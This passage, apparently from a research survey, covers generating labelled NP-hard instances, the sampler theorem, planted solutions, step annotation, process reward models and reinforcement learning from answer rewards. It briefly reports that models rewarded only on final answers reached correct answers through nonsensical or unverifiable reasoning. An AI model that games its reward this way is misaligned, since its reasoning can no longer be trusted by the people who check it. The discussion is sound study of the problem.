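A model is more likely to use its written steps when it cannot solve the problem without them, as with the longest word problems. Even then, a reader has to check each conclusion as well as the calculations, because Patel's model often did the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

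For NP-hard problems, a reader can often check the answer without knowing whether the trace is faithful. The reader can test a satisfying assignment without the trace, and a complete search trace proves a formula unsatisfiable however the model reached its answer. But a single invalid step can make that proof invalid even when the answer is right. Some traces from Pan and colleagues' models contained such a step, so a program should check a trace before anyone relies on it as a proof.

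## Can solved examples of NP-hard problems be generated cheaply and without bias?

Models that learn from solver traces need many of them. Pan and colleagues used 500,000 formulas, and a shortage of examples may be one reason models learned so little from Patel's traces. A solver can supply both the answer and the trace, but its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the instance. Choosing an answer first and building an instance around it takes far less computation. However, if NP and coNP differ, no fast method can generate every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct label.

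### The sampler theorem

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) defines a sampler for a yes-or-no problem as a randomised program that outputs correctly labelled instances. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time. The definition includes data augmentation, in which researchers label a small set of instances with a solver and then enlarge the set by changing the instances in ways that preserve their labels.

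A randomised program is an ordinary program with an extra input, a string u of random bits. The same u always gives the same instance and label. For satisfiability, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose an efficient sampler outputs the formula x with the label "unsatisfiable" when its random bits are u.
2. The sampler stops after polynomially many steps, so it can read only polynomially many bits. The part of u that it uses is therefore short.
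3. Anyone who has x and u can rerun the sampler and see it output x with that label. The sampler never mislabels a formula, so this proves that x is unsatisfiable.
4. So u is a short certificate for the answer "no". If the sampler could output every unsatisfiable formula, every "no" would have such a certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

If NP and coNP differ, the sampler must therefore miss some unsatisfiable formulas. It must miss infinitely many, because a programmer could list a finite number of exceptions in a table. The random bits certify "yes" labels in the same way, so the instances the sampler produces form a problem in NP ∩ coNP, the class in which both answers have short certificates. An NP-hard problem cannot belong to that class unless NP equals coNP, so an efficient sampler always draws from a sub-problem that is easier in this sense.

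Yehuda and colleagues also construct an NP-hard problem for which any efficient sampler produces instances whose first bit is, with high probability, the label. A model could then score almost 100% by copying that bit, without learning anything about the original problem. This problem is artificial, and nobody has shown that satisfiability or route planning behaves like it.

The theorem does not establish how common the missing instances are. There could be infinitely many, yet they could make up only a tiny share of the instances at each size. An "easier" problem may also still be hard. For example, deciding whether a whole number has a factor below a given bound is in NP ∩ coNP, because a list of the number's prime factors settles the question either way. No efficient algorithm for this problem on ordinary computers is publicly known.

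### An experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues trained a neural network on conjunctive query containment to see how much a fast generator can distort results. A conjunctive query retrieves everything in a database that meets a list of conditions. Given two queries, the network had to decide whether the results of one are among the results of the other, whatever the database contains. For example, customers who ordered a book and live in Lyon are always among the customers who ordered a book. The general problem is NP-complete because the conditions can link many unknown items to one another.

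The researchers sampled queries near this problem's phase transition, labelled them with the Vampire theorem prover, and used augmentation to produce millions more. The network reached 94.2% accuracy on new test data from the same generator, but 80.4% and 64.7% on two test sets labelled independently of the generator.

A test set from the same generator as the training data can therefore greatly overstate what a model has learned. The experiment does not show that NP-hardness caused the drop in accuracy, because neural networks often lose accuracy when test data differ from training data, even on easy problems. It measured the drop for one network and one generator, while the theorem covers every fast generator but shows only that each must leave something out.

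### Planting a solution

Satisfiable formulas are easy to generate. A program picks a random assignment, writes random clauses and keeps those that the assignment satisfies. This assignment, called a planted solution, certifies that the formula is satisfiable without any need to solve it. Every satisfiable formula can arise this way, so the instances that must be missing under the theorem are all unsatisfiable in this case.

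Planting makes formulas with more solutions appear more often. The three variables in a clause can have eight patterns of "not" signs, and any given assignment satisfies seven of them. Every assignment therefore satisfies the same number of formulas of a given size, so a formula's chance of appearing is proportional to its number of solutions. A formula with 20 solutions appears 20 times as often as one with a single solution.

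The signs also contain clues to the planted assignment. Each literal is true in four of the seven permitted patterns, so a variable appears with the sign that matches its planted value 4/7 of the time. Near the phase transition, a variable appears about 13 times on average. With 13 appearances, the more common sign matches the planted value about 70% of the time. A model could learn to get most values right by counting signs, without any search.

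In 2005, Dimitris Achlioptas, Haixia Jia and Cristopher Moore proposed to remedy this by requiring every clause to hold under both the planted assignment and its opposite. That leaves six sign patterns, in which each literal is true half the time, so counting how often each variable appears negated reveals nothing about the planted assignment. Their experiments suggested that these formulas are much harder to solve than ordinary planted ones. Cryptography also depends on planted problems that people believe to be hard, so a fast generator need not produce only easy instances.

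How a generator writes down a problem can matter as much as how it chooses the solution. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of a polynomial built from the roots 3, 5 and 7. If the training data show it as

2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7),

a model will learn to read the roots off the page. Multiplied out, the same polynomial is

2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210,

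and the roots are no longer visible.

Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, used a similar disguise for an NP-hard problem in algebra. A Gröbner basis is a simplified form of a system of polynomial equations, and computing one is a generalisation of Gaussian elimination. Their generator starts with the simplified system and complicates it. Take y² − 2 = 0 and x − y = 0, whose solutions are easy to find. Adding x times the second left-hand side to the first, and then y times the new first one to the second, gives

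x² − xy + y² − 2 = 0 and x²y − xy² + y³ + x − 3y = 0.

Both operations are reversible, so the solutions stay the same, but they are much harder to see. Generating examples this way was a few orders of magnitude faster than computing the bases from random systems.

*HATSolver* (2025) used the same generator with a different type of transformer. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), this approach reached systems with 13 variables, compared with five in the original study. *HATSolver* also cites a 2025 proof by Kambe and others that the generated samples are "sufficiently general". This is consistent with the sampler theorem because the generator covers only one class of systems. Kera and colleagues chose systems with at least one solution but only finitely many, so the training data never includes systems with no solution. They accept that transformers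 cannot solve the general problem efficiently and aim for accuracy within a chosen class.

Choosing the solution first provides a certificate, but not a method for finding it. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes to produce a factoring problem with a known answer. A record of the multiplication shows how to check the factors, but it doesn't show how to find them from their product.

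The same holds for satisfiability. A program given the planted assignment can easily write a solution path, but a search trace must also show why wrong guesses fail. Each wrong guess leaves a smaller, unsatisfiable formula that the search must refute before backtracking. Even the trace for a satisfiable formula may therefore contain long proofs that parts of the search have no solution.

### Proofs for the "no" instances

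If a formula is unsatisfiable, the whole trace is such a proof. The resolution system mentioned in the first section has a single rule. It takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and derives a new clause made of everything else in them. For example, it derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). A proof is complete when it derives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

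Any failed DPLL search can be rewritten as a resolution proof. With the fifth clause added, the small formula from the first section has these clauses:

1. (not x1 or x2)
2. (not x1 or not x2 or x3)
3. (not x2 or not x3)
4. (x1 or x3)
5. (x1 or not x3)

The branch with x1 true fails at clause 3. Combining clauses 2 and 3 removes x3 and gives (not x1 or not x2). Combining that with clause 1 removes x2 and gives (not x1), which rules out this branch. In the branch with x1 false, clauses 4 and 5 combine to give (x1). Since (not x1) and (x1) contradict each other, combining them gives the empty clause.

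The rewritten proof is longer than the search by at most a small factor, so a formula with no short resolution proof has no short DPLL trace. The pigeonhole formulas in Haken's theorem are an example. A generator can write them for any number of pigeons and immediately label them "unsatisfiable", but their shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with that number, so the traces soon become too long to write.

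Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that such formulas are common among random formulas with three variables per clause and a fixed ratio of at least six clauses per variable. As the number of variables grows, almost all of these random formulas are unsatisfiable and require exponentially long resolution proofs.

Yehuda and colleagues proved their theorem for labels, but it extends to traces. Deleting the traces from the output of a fast program that generates correct labels with traces leaves a fast sampler of labeled instances, so the program must also miss infinitely many instances. For complete DPLL traces, a stronger conclusion follows from the results of Haken and of Chvátal and Szemerédi. A polynomial-time program cannot write an exponentially long trace, so for large n it must leave out almost all of those random formulas. This stronger conclusion does not depend on any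 unproved assumption such as NP ≠ coNP.

The length of a proof depends on the proof system. Systems that can express counting arguments have short proofs for the pigeonhole formulas, and Gaussian elimination quickly refutes the parity formulas that Verma used. A designer who knows what makes a family of formulas unsatisfiable could write shorter traces in a suitable system. But if NP and coNP differ, no system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

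Requiring a quick proof for every "no" limits the unsatisfiable formulas a generator can produce. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) describes a generator that picks three variables and adds all eight clauses that contain them, one for each pattern of signs. Every assignment violates one of the eight, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever other clauses the generator adds. The proof involves only those three variables, however large the formula is. A search trace that went straight to them would be very short, and such traces would not train a model to refute formulas whose contradiction is spread over many clauses. The model could also skip the search and look for eight clauses with the same three variables, a pattern that random formulas of any reasonable size almost never contain.

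### What solvers can still label

The sampler theorem does not apply to generators that call a solver, because a solver may take exponential time. Like NP-hardness, it also does not apply to any single formula size, where a solver can in principle label every formula correctly.

Gal and colleagues timed how long CaDiCaL, a leading solver, took to produce one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable random formula near the phase transition. The table compares CaDiCaL with their own generator.

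| Variables | Labelling with a solver | Generating without a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
| 100 | 9 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 150 | 66 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| 200 | 0.5 seconds | 7 milliseconds |
| 250 | 4 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| 500 | about a day (extrapolated) | 19 milliseconds |

Pan and colleagues tested their trained models on formulas with at most 20 variables. A solver could label 500,000 formulas of that size in about four minutes, so no shortcut is needed. At 250 variables, the same number would take one processor about 12 days, which is still practical. The 500-variable figure comes from a fitted curve, not a measurement, but the trend suggests that exact labels soon become impractical for random formulas near the threshold. These times exclude writing or checking proofs of unsatisfiability, so full traces would take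 longer.

The experiments with solver traces described earlier used formulas of up to 50 variables, standard Sudokus and Countdown problems of up to six numbers. A conventional program can solve all of these, so the experiments could avoid the bias of a fast sampler. The theorem matters more for plans to train on instances too large for a solver.

Random instances of a given size may include very few hard ones, so a set of problems with exact labels can still be unrepresentative. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Learning to Sample Hard Instances for Graph Algorithms*, trained a neural network to propose graphs and rewarded it when a particular algorithm took a long time to solve them. In many settings, it found graphs that were a few to several orders of magnitude harder than randomly sampled graphs of the same size. A training set of random instances may contain nothing comparable. However,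 the method has to run the algorithm on every proposed graph, and a graph that is hard for one algorithm may be easy for another.

### Tests on problems from another source

Later studies have tested models on problems that their training generators did not produce. Gal and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between linked variables and clauses, to classify formulas from a standard benchmark as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The benchmark has equal numbers of each. With ordinary planted training data, accuracy stayed close to 50% no matter how many formulas they used. They then matched the training formulas to the benchmark in clause length, how often each variable appears and how many literals are true in each clause. Trained on 10,000 of these formulas, the network reached 64.0% accuracy on benchmark formulas of 10 to 40 variables.

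Matching the benchmark clearly helped, but 64% is a poor score on formulas that take a solver milliseconds. Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training set also helped only slightly, raising the share of clauses satisfied by the network's proposed assignments from 94.3% to 95.1%, compared with 87.5% for a random assignment.

Planted data worked much better for Alfarano and colleagues. They looked for Lyapunov functions, quantities like energy that never increase as a system evolves and so prove that the system is stable. No general method for finding one is known. The researchers chose functions at random, built five systems of equations around each, for a million systems in all, and trained a transformer to recover the functions. They also used a conventional solver to make test sets from small random systems. With 50 guesses per problem, the transformer solved about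 100% of new planted problems and 73% of the solver-made ones.

The transformer evidently learned more than how to reverse the generator, because with that alone it should have failed almost completely on the solver-made problems. The gap of 27 points still shows that planting introduced a bias. Models trained only on solver-made data had an even larger gap in the other direction, solving 10% to 15% of the planted problems. The solver-made sets were much smaller, and their systems had at most three equations, compared with five in the planted set, because the solver could not handle larger ones. Data from a slow generator can therefore be biased towards problems that its solver can handle.

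Alfarano and colleagues added only 300 solver-made examples to the million planted ones, and accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the solver-made problems and from 35% to 89% on a second solver-made set. The 300 examples came from this second set, whose problems require a slightly different kind of function, so part of the larger gain may come from learning the new task.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that the sampler theorem's warning also applies to small sets of solver-labelled instances, since a fast generator could have produced the same set. This argument is weaker than the theorem because a small random sample can miss important cases but does not systematically exclude them, as a fast sampler must.

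Their experiments still reveal a weakness. They trained NeuroSAT, a graph neural network for satisfiability, on solver-labelled formulas with 10 to 40 variables, then changed test formulas in ways that could not alter the correct answer. In a satisfiable formula, for example, they could add or delete literals as long as a known solution still satisfied every clause. When they chose the changes most likely to mislead the network, its accuracy fell from 89% to 50%. Changing 0.2% of the literals this way made it miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas, while random changes had almost no effect. Further training on altered formulas raised accuracy against such changes only to 54%.

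The labels in this experiment were exact, so the sampler theorem cannot explain the failure. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the network relied on superficial features of its training formulas, but acknowledge that it may have been too weak for the task. NeuroSAT also answers without a written trace, and the study did not test whether models that write out a search are equally fragile.

The mixture that worked for Alfarano and colleagues still needs a solver, which becomes too slow as problems grow. Gal and colleagues estimate that one processor could label 300 pairs of random formulas with 250 variables in about 20 minutes, but would need almost a year for 300 pairs with 500 variables. When problems are too large for the solver, a model has to learn from planted instances or apply what it learned on smaller problems. Models trained on search traces have mostly failed at the latter.

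## What do annotated traces cost, and what do they buy?

A conventional solver can write traces for small formulas and Sudokus at almost no cost, but for many problems no such program exists. People or a stronger model must then write the steps, or the weaker model can write its own and a person or a program can mark them as right or wrong. Almost all the evidence about these methods comes from school and competition mathematics, so it bears only indirectly on NP-hard problems.

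### Solutions and labels written by people

OpenAI paid people to write GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and workers for Surge AI, a data-labelling company, brought the total to about 8,500. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, so the writers needed no special training. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded those that produced different answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

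Training on the steps made the models of the time much more accurate. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

For its next collection, PRM800K, OpenAI had people judge steps instead of writing them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step. They produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the researchers removed quality checks and unfinished work. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions to join the main phase.

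Labellers must be chosen carefully even for school mathematics. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) recruited people to find the first mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entrance test, and the researchers later dropped the training labels of four of the 21, who disagreed too often with the others. Mistakes were especially hard to spot in solutions with a correct final answer. Two raters agreed on 87% of these solutions, but most contained no mistake, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.34.

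None of these three papers reports what the annotation cost. Uesato and colleagues say only that DeepMind's policy is to pay at least the local living wage. If each solution in PRM800K took five minutes to annotate, the full dataset would have taken roughly 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person.

Expert-written traces are much scarcer. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to just 50 hard competition problems. The writers were students, professors and engineers who had once competed in mathematics. They were volunteers, so this collection does not indicate a market price either.

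### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K. Another was given only five worked solutions, in its prompt, and then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each version made 96 attempts per problem and gave its most common answer. In some tests, a second model trained to score solutions, called a reward model, helped choose among the attempts.

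| Training of the model | Reward model | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a mistake in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

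The written solutions contain hundreds of tokens per problem, compared with at most four for an answer, but they barely improved the final answers. Their main benefit was better reasoning. A model trained only on whether its answers were right could reach a correct answer through nonsensical reasoning. In one example, it gave the correct number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

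The figures for faulty steps are imprecise because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough. But the models trained on written solutions made fewer such mistakes with or without a reward model.

The reward model trained only on answers scored steps quite well. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The warning applies strongly to yes-or-no questions about satisfiability, because a badly flawed search can still end in the right answer half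 the time.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder mathematics. They trained only reward models, which chose among solutions from a fixed model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

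These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of feedback covered the same solutions. Human labels would have been too expensive, so their best reward model provided the step labels. Step feedback was better at every amount of data. Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that the answer is wrong provides little information. A step label also shows where the first error is.

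They attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one to the amount of feedback. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and in the smaller experiment a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of answer feedback.

Lightman and colleagues measured how much step labels help a reward model choose the best of many attempts. For many NP-hard problems, a program can check or score each proposed solution, so this choice requires no labels or reward model. Step labels would then be useful only if they helped a model produce better attempts, which the study did not test.

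### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with repeated sampling. To judge a step, a model called the completer reads the solution through that step and finishes it several times. A program then compares the resulting answers with the known correct one. The step's soft label is the share of completions that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If five of eight completions succeed after the third step and none after the fourth, the soft labels are 0.625 and 0, the hard labels are 1 and 0, and the fourth step is probably a mistake.

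A solution with eight steps of 50 tokens each is 400 tokens long. If each step is labelled using eight completions, each completion after the first step has to write the other seven steps, each one after the second step has to write six, and so on down to one. The last step needs no completions because it already gives the answer. One completion per step therefore adds up to 28 steps, or 1,400 tokens, and eight per step add up to 11,200 tokens, which is 28 times as many as it takes to write the solution.

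This ratio is N(K − 1)/2 for a solution with K steps and N completions per step, so longer traces take disproportionately more computing to label. A trace of 100 such steps has 5,000 tokens, but labelling it would take almost two million. At 2,000 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a small model on one modern processor, labelling the eight-step solution takes about six seconds. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions, which would take about a month at this rate. They acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing but say it is still much cheaper than human annotation.

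The labels were useful for training as well as for choosing answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward after every step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder competition problems. Rewards from a model trained on answers raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

The hard labels matched human judgements on 86% of 160 steps when each step had four completions. Accuracy fell with more completions, because a bad step is labelled good if even one completion reaches the right answer by luck. That test used a completer with 70 billion parameters. The full collection used one with 7 billion and eight completions per step, so its labels may be less accurate.

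In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same reward model on labels from three sources. They scored how well it located the first error in a solution, from 0 to 100, and measured how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating errors | Correct answer picked |
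|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even with less than a third as many examples. Yet none of the three reward models picked answers better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the answer-picking test favours reward models that tolerate faulty reasoning, because it counts any solution with a correct answer as correct. They also filtered the cheap labels, keeping only the examples on which the judge and the sampled completions agreed about the first error. A reward model trained on this 40% of the data located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's full set.

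Reliable labels are still hard to get without exhaustive human work. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this the central challenge for reward models of this kind. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer questions. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 cases. But when a stronger model checked the labels, agreement was 0.82 for answers and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on the scale where 0 is chance.

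Sampling has two further weaknesses on NP-hard problems. If an instance is too hard for the completer, every completion fails and even the correct steps get a label of 0. If the answer is just "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", nearly every step gets a hard label of 1, because eight random guesses include at least one correct verdict 99.6% of the time. Asking for a satisfying assignment avoids the lucky guesses, but only for satisfiable formulas.

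### Traces from stronger models

Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, needs no annotators, and surprisingly few traces can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. The model's score on AIME, an American school competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, though the test has only 30 problems, so this is a gain from eight correct answers to 15. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 57.1% on AIME with 817 examples, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many.

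The final set takes more work to build than its size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues generated traces for 59,000 questions, then selected the 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 gave only slightly better ones. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used several models to discard those that were too easy. In both cases, other developers had also paid to train the stronger models.

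Ye and colleagues argue that such small sets work because the model already learned the mathematics from its original training text, and the examples only show it how to use that knowledge. If so, the method may do little to teach a model a search procedure it has never learned. That would fit Patel's experiment, in which a model learned almost nothing about solving cryptarithms from up to a few thousand traces.

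Larger sets of traces may teach a model new skills. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek R1 could solve problems that the original model could not. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models. None of these studies varied the number of traces on a task that the model could not already do, so it is unclear how many a new skill requires.

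### Why human traces may teach less

Du and colleagues compared human-written and model-written traces for the same 50 problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of traces and tested it on 256 problems from recent competitions. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The researchers also tried solutions from an ordinary model told to explore, doubt and check its work.

| Source of training examples | Number | Problems solved |
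|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, correct answers | 50 | 19.3% |
| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% |
| Ordinary model told to explore | 4,953 | 11.5% |
| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% |
| People, fourth version edited by a model | 50 | 10.0% |

The human solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the volunteers revised them three times to make them more like real problem-solving. Even so, they helped the model no more than putting 20 of the reasoning model's traces in its prompt, which gave 5.4%.

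Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions were harder to learn from because several people wrote them, in different styles. They also noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and so state conclusions before the steps that led to them. A reasoning model writes its steps in the order it finds them, so the difference resembles that between a solution path and a search trace. But the fourth version put the steps in order of discovery, and it did not help. Phrases such as "but wait" did not explain the difference either, since removing the most common ones from the model's traces hardly changed the result.

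Consistent style can't fully explain the result, because the ordinary model's solutions were also uniform, yet the student learned much less from them than from the reasoning model's. The reasoning model's text may have been easier for the student to predict, since both models belong to the Qwen family. Patel's model likewise learned more from its own solutions than from hand-written ones. A shared family isn't essential, though, as the *s1* model learned from Gemini. The volunteers may also have left out most of their false starts, which are tedious to record. The experiment compared only 50 problems and one student model, so it can't settle which explanation is right, and a larger collection of human solutions might work better.

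### Checking a trace without solving the problem

In the mathematics studies, Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answers, and Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a complete solution as well. For a problem that nobody has solved, a labeller has neither and can only check whether each step follows from the ones before.

A program can often label reasoning steps better than a person can. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes labelling the steps of logic problems with Z3, an automatic reasoning program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes programmed checks for each type of step in place of a learned judge, which can make mistakes.

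Search traces suit this approach well. To confirm that "clause 2 forces x3 true", a checker needs only clause 2 and the current assignment. It can verify every forced value, contradiction and backtrack in a long trace, even if neither the checker nor its author could have solved the formula.

A guess is different because it isn't derived from earlier steps and doesn't break any rule. To label a guess as good or bad before the search finishes, an annotator would have to know whether the remaining formula can be satisfied. The same obstacle limits the Diligent Learner on satisfiability.

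Optimisation problems have a similar gap, since confirming that a valid tour is the shortest usually requires a solver. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) could keep only optimal solutions when they collected 9,000 model-written traces for NP-hard graph problems in *NPG-Muse*, because the graphs were small enough for exact solvers. On larger graphs, a checker could still reject invalid tours and rank valid ones by length, but it could not show an annotator which early choice had ruled out the best route.

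## Can rewards for correct answers replace annotated steps?

If a program can check a final answer, a model can learn from its own attempts without anyone writing or labelling the steps. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. On NP-hard problems, this has taught small models to obey the rules far more often, but it has improved the quality of their solutions less.

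### What a program can reward

Many NP-hard problems suit this training because a proposed solution is quick to check even when it is hard to find. For optimisation problems, the best solution doesn't need to be known. Lin, Gao and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) that in a travelling salesperson problem, the checking program can give shorter valid tours higher rewards. Claims that a solution is optimal and "no" answers are harder to reward, since confirming them can take a solver or a very long proof.

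### One round of training

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that gives 1 point for the correct format. Suppose a simple algorithm has found a tour of length 100 for a travelling salesperson problem. A valid tour from the model then earns a further 100 divided by its length, and an invalid one loses 1.5 points.

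| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tour of length 125 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.13 |
| Valid tour of length 200 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Tour that misses a city | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −1.00 |
| Tour that repeats a city | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −1.00 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's average (0.575), divided by the group's standard deviation (1.08). Training raises the probability of every token in the first two attempts and lowers it for the other two. It also limits how far one update can move the model. A useless or mistaken step in the first attempt gets as much credit as the steps that produced the good tour.

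If all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no correct attempt leaves no successful reasoning to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. This may be why reinforcement learning failed on Patel's cryptarithms, which the model almost never solved. For this reason, Li, Fang and colleagues start with easy problems and increase the difficulty as the model improves.

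The example also relies on a reference tour. Without one, tour lengths from different instances are hard to compare, and an instance with large distances can dominate the training. Lin and colleagues therefore rank attempts only against others on the same instance. They also give the best attempt clearly more credit than the rest, because a mediocre method that appears many times in a group can otherwise collect more total credit than a better method that appears once.

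In one experiment, two models wrote programs that searched for solutions. Training them on 12 contest problems with no known best answer improved their ranking on similar problems by about 9%. It also raised their scores on ordinary programming problems by 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Training on raw scores did not reliably improve results on those ordinary problems.

### STaR and DeepSeek-R1

An earlier form of self-training needs no advantages or negative rewards. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It works as follows:

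1. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the model writes reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. The trainer keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the trainer reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If this succeeds, the trainer keeps the reasoning but removes the hint.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, then repeats the process with the improved model.

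The third step helps with problems the model cannot yet solve, but it has a drawback for search problems. A model that has seen a satisfying assignment can justify it by just checking the clauses. The resulting record, like a solution path, doesn't show how anyone could have found the assignment.

STaR starts from a few worked examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a large model can learn long reasoning without them. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a general language model, without fine-tuning on example solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), all the rewards came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right, by matching it or running code, and whether the output had the required format.

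R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, R1, Guo and colleagues first collected thousands of examples in a more conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning. They next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own solutions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero shows that strong reasoning did not depend on the conversational examples, which served largely to make R1's text readable. But the original language model had probably seen many worked solutions in its training text, so R1-Zero probably did not learn step-by-step reasoning from rewards alone.

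A reward for the answer also does not directly encourage correct or relevant steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested, among other things, whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning. It found that rewarding answers alone did not ensure that a reader could verify the reasoning or that the answer depended on it. In the maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning likewise improved the answers but made the traces less valid.

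### When rewards favour the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when a reward for the final answer also teaches the right steps. In their model of training, a language model already has a set of basic operations and has to learn which one to use at each position in its chain of thought. As in STaR, it learns only from attempts that succeed. Whether training makes a step more likely depends on its task-advantage ratio:

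ratio = P(success if the model chooses the step) / P(success if it does not).

On average, training makes a step more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

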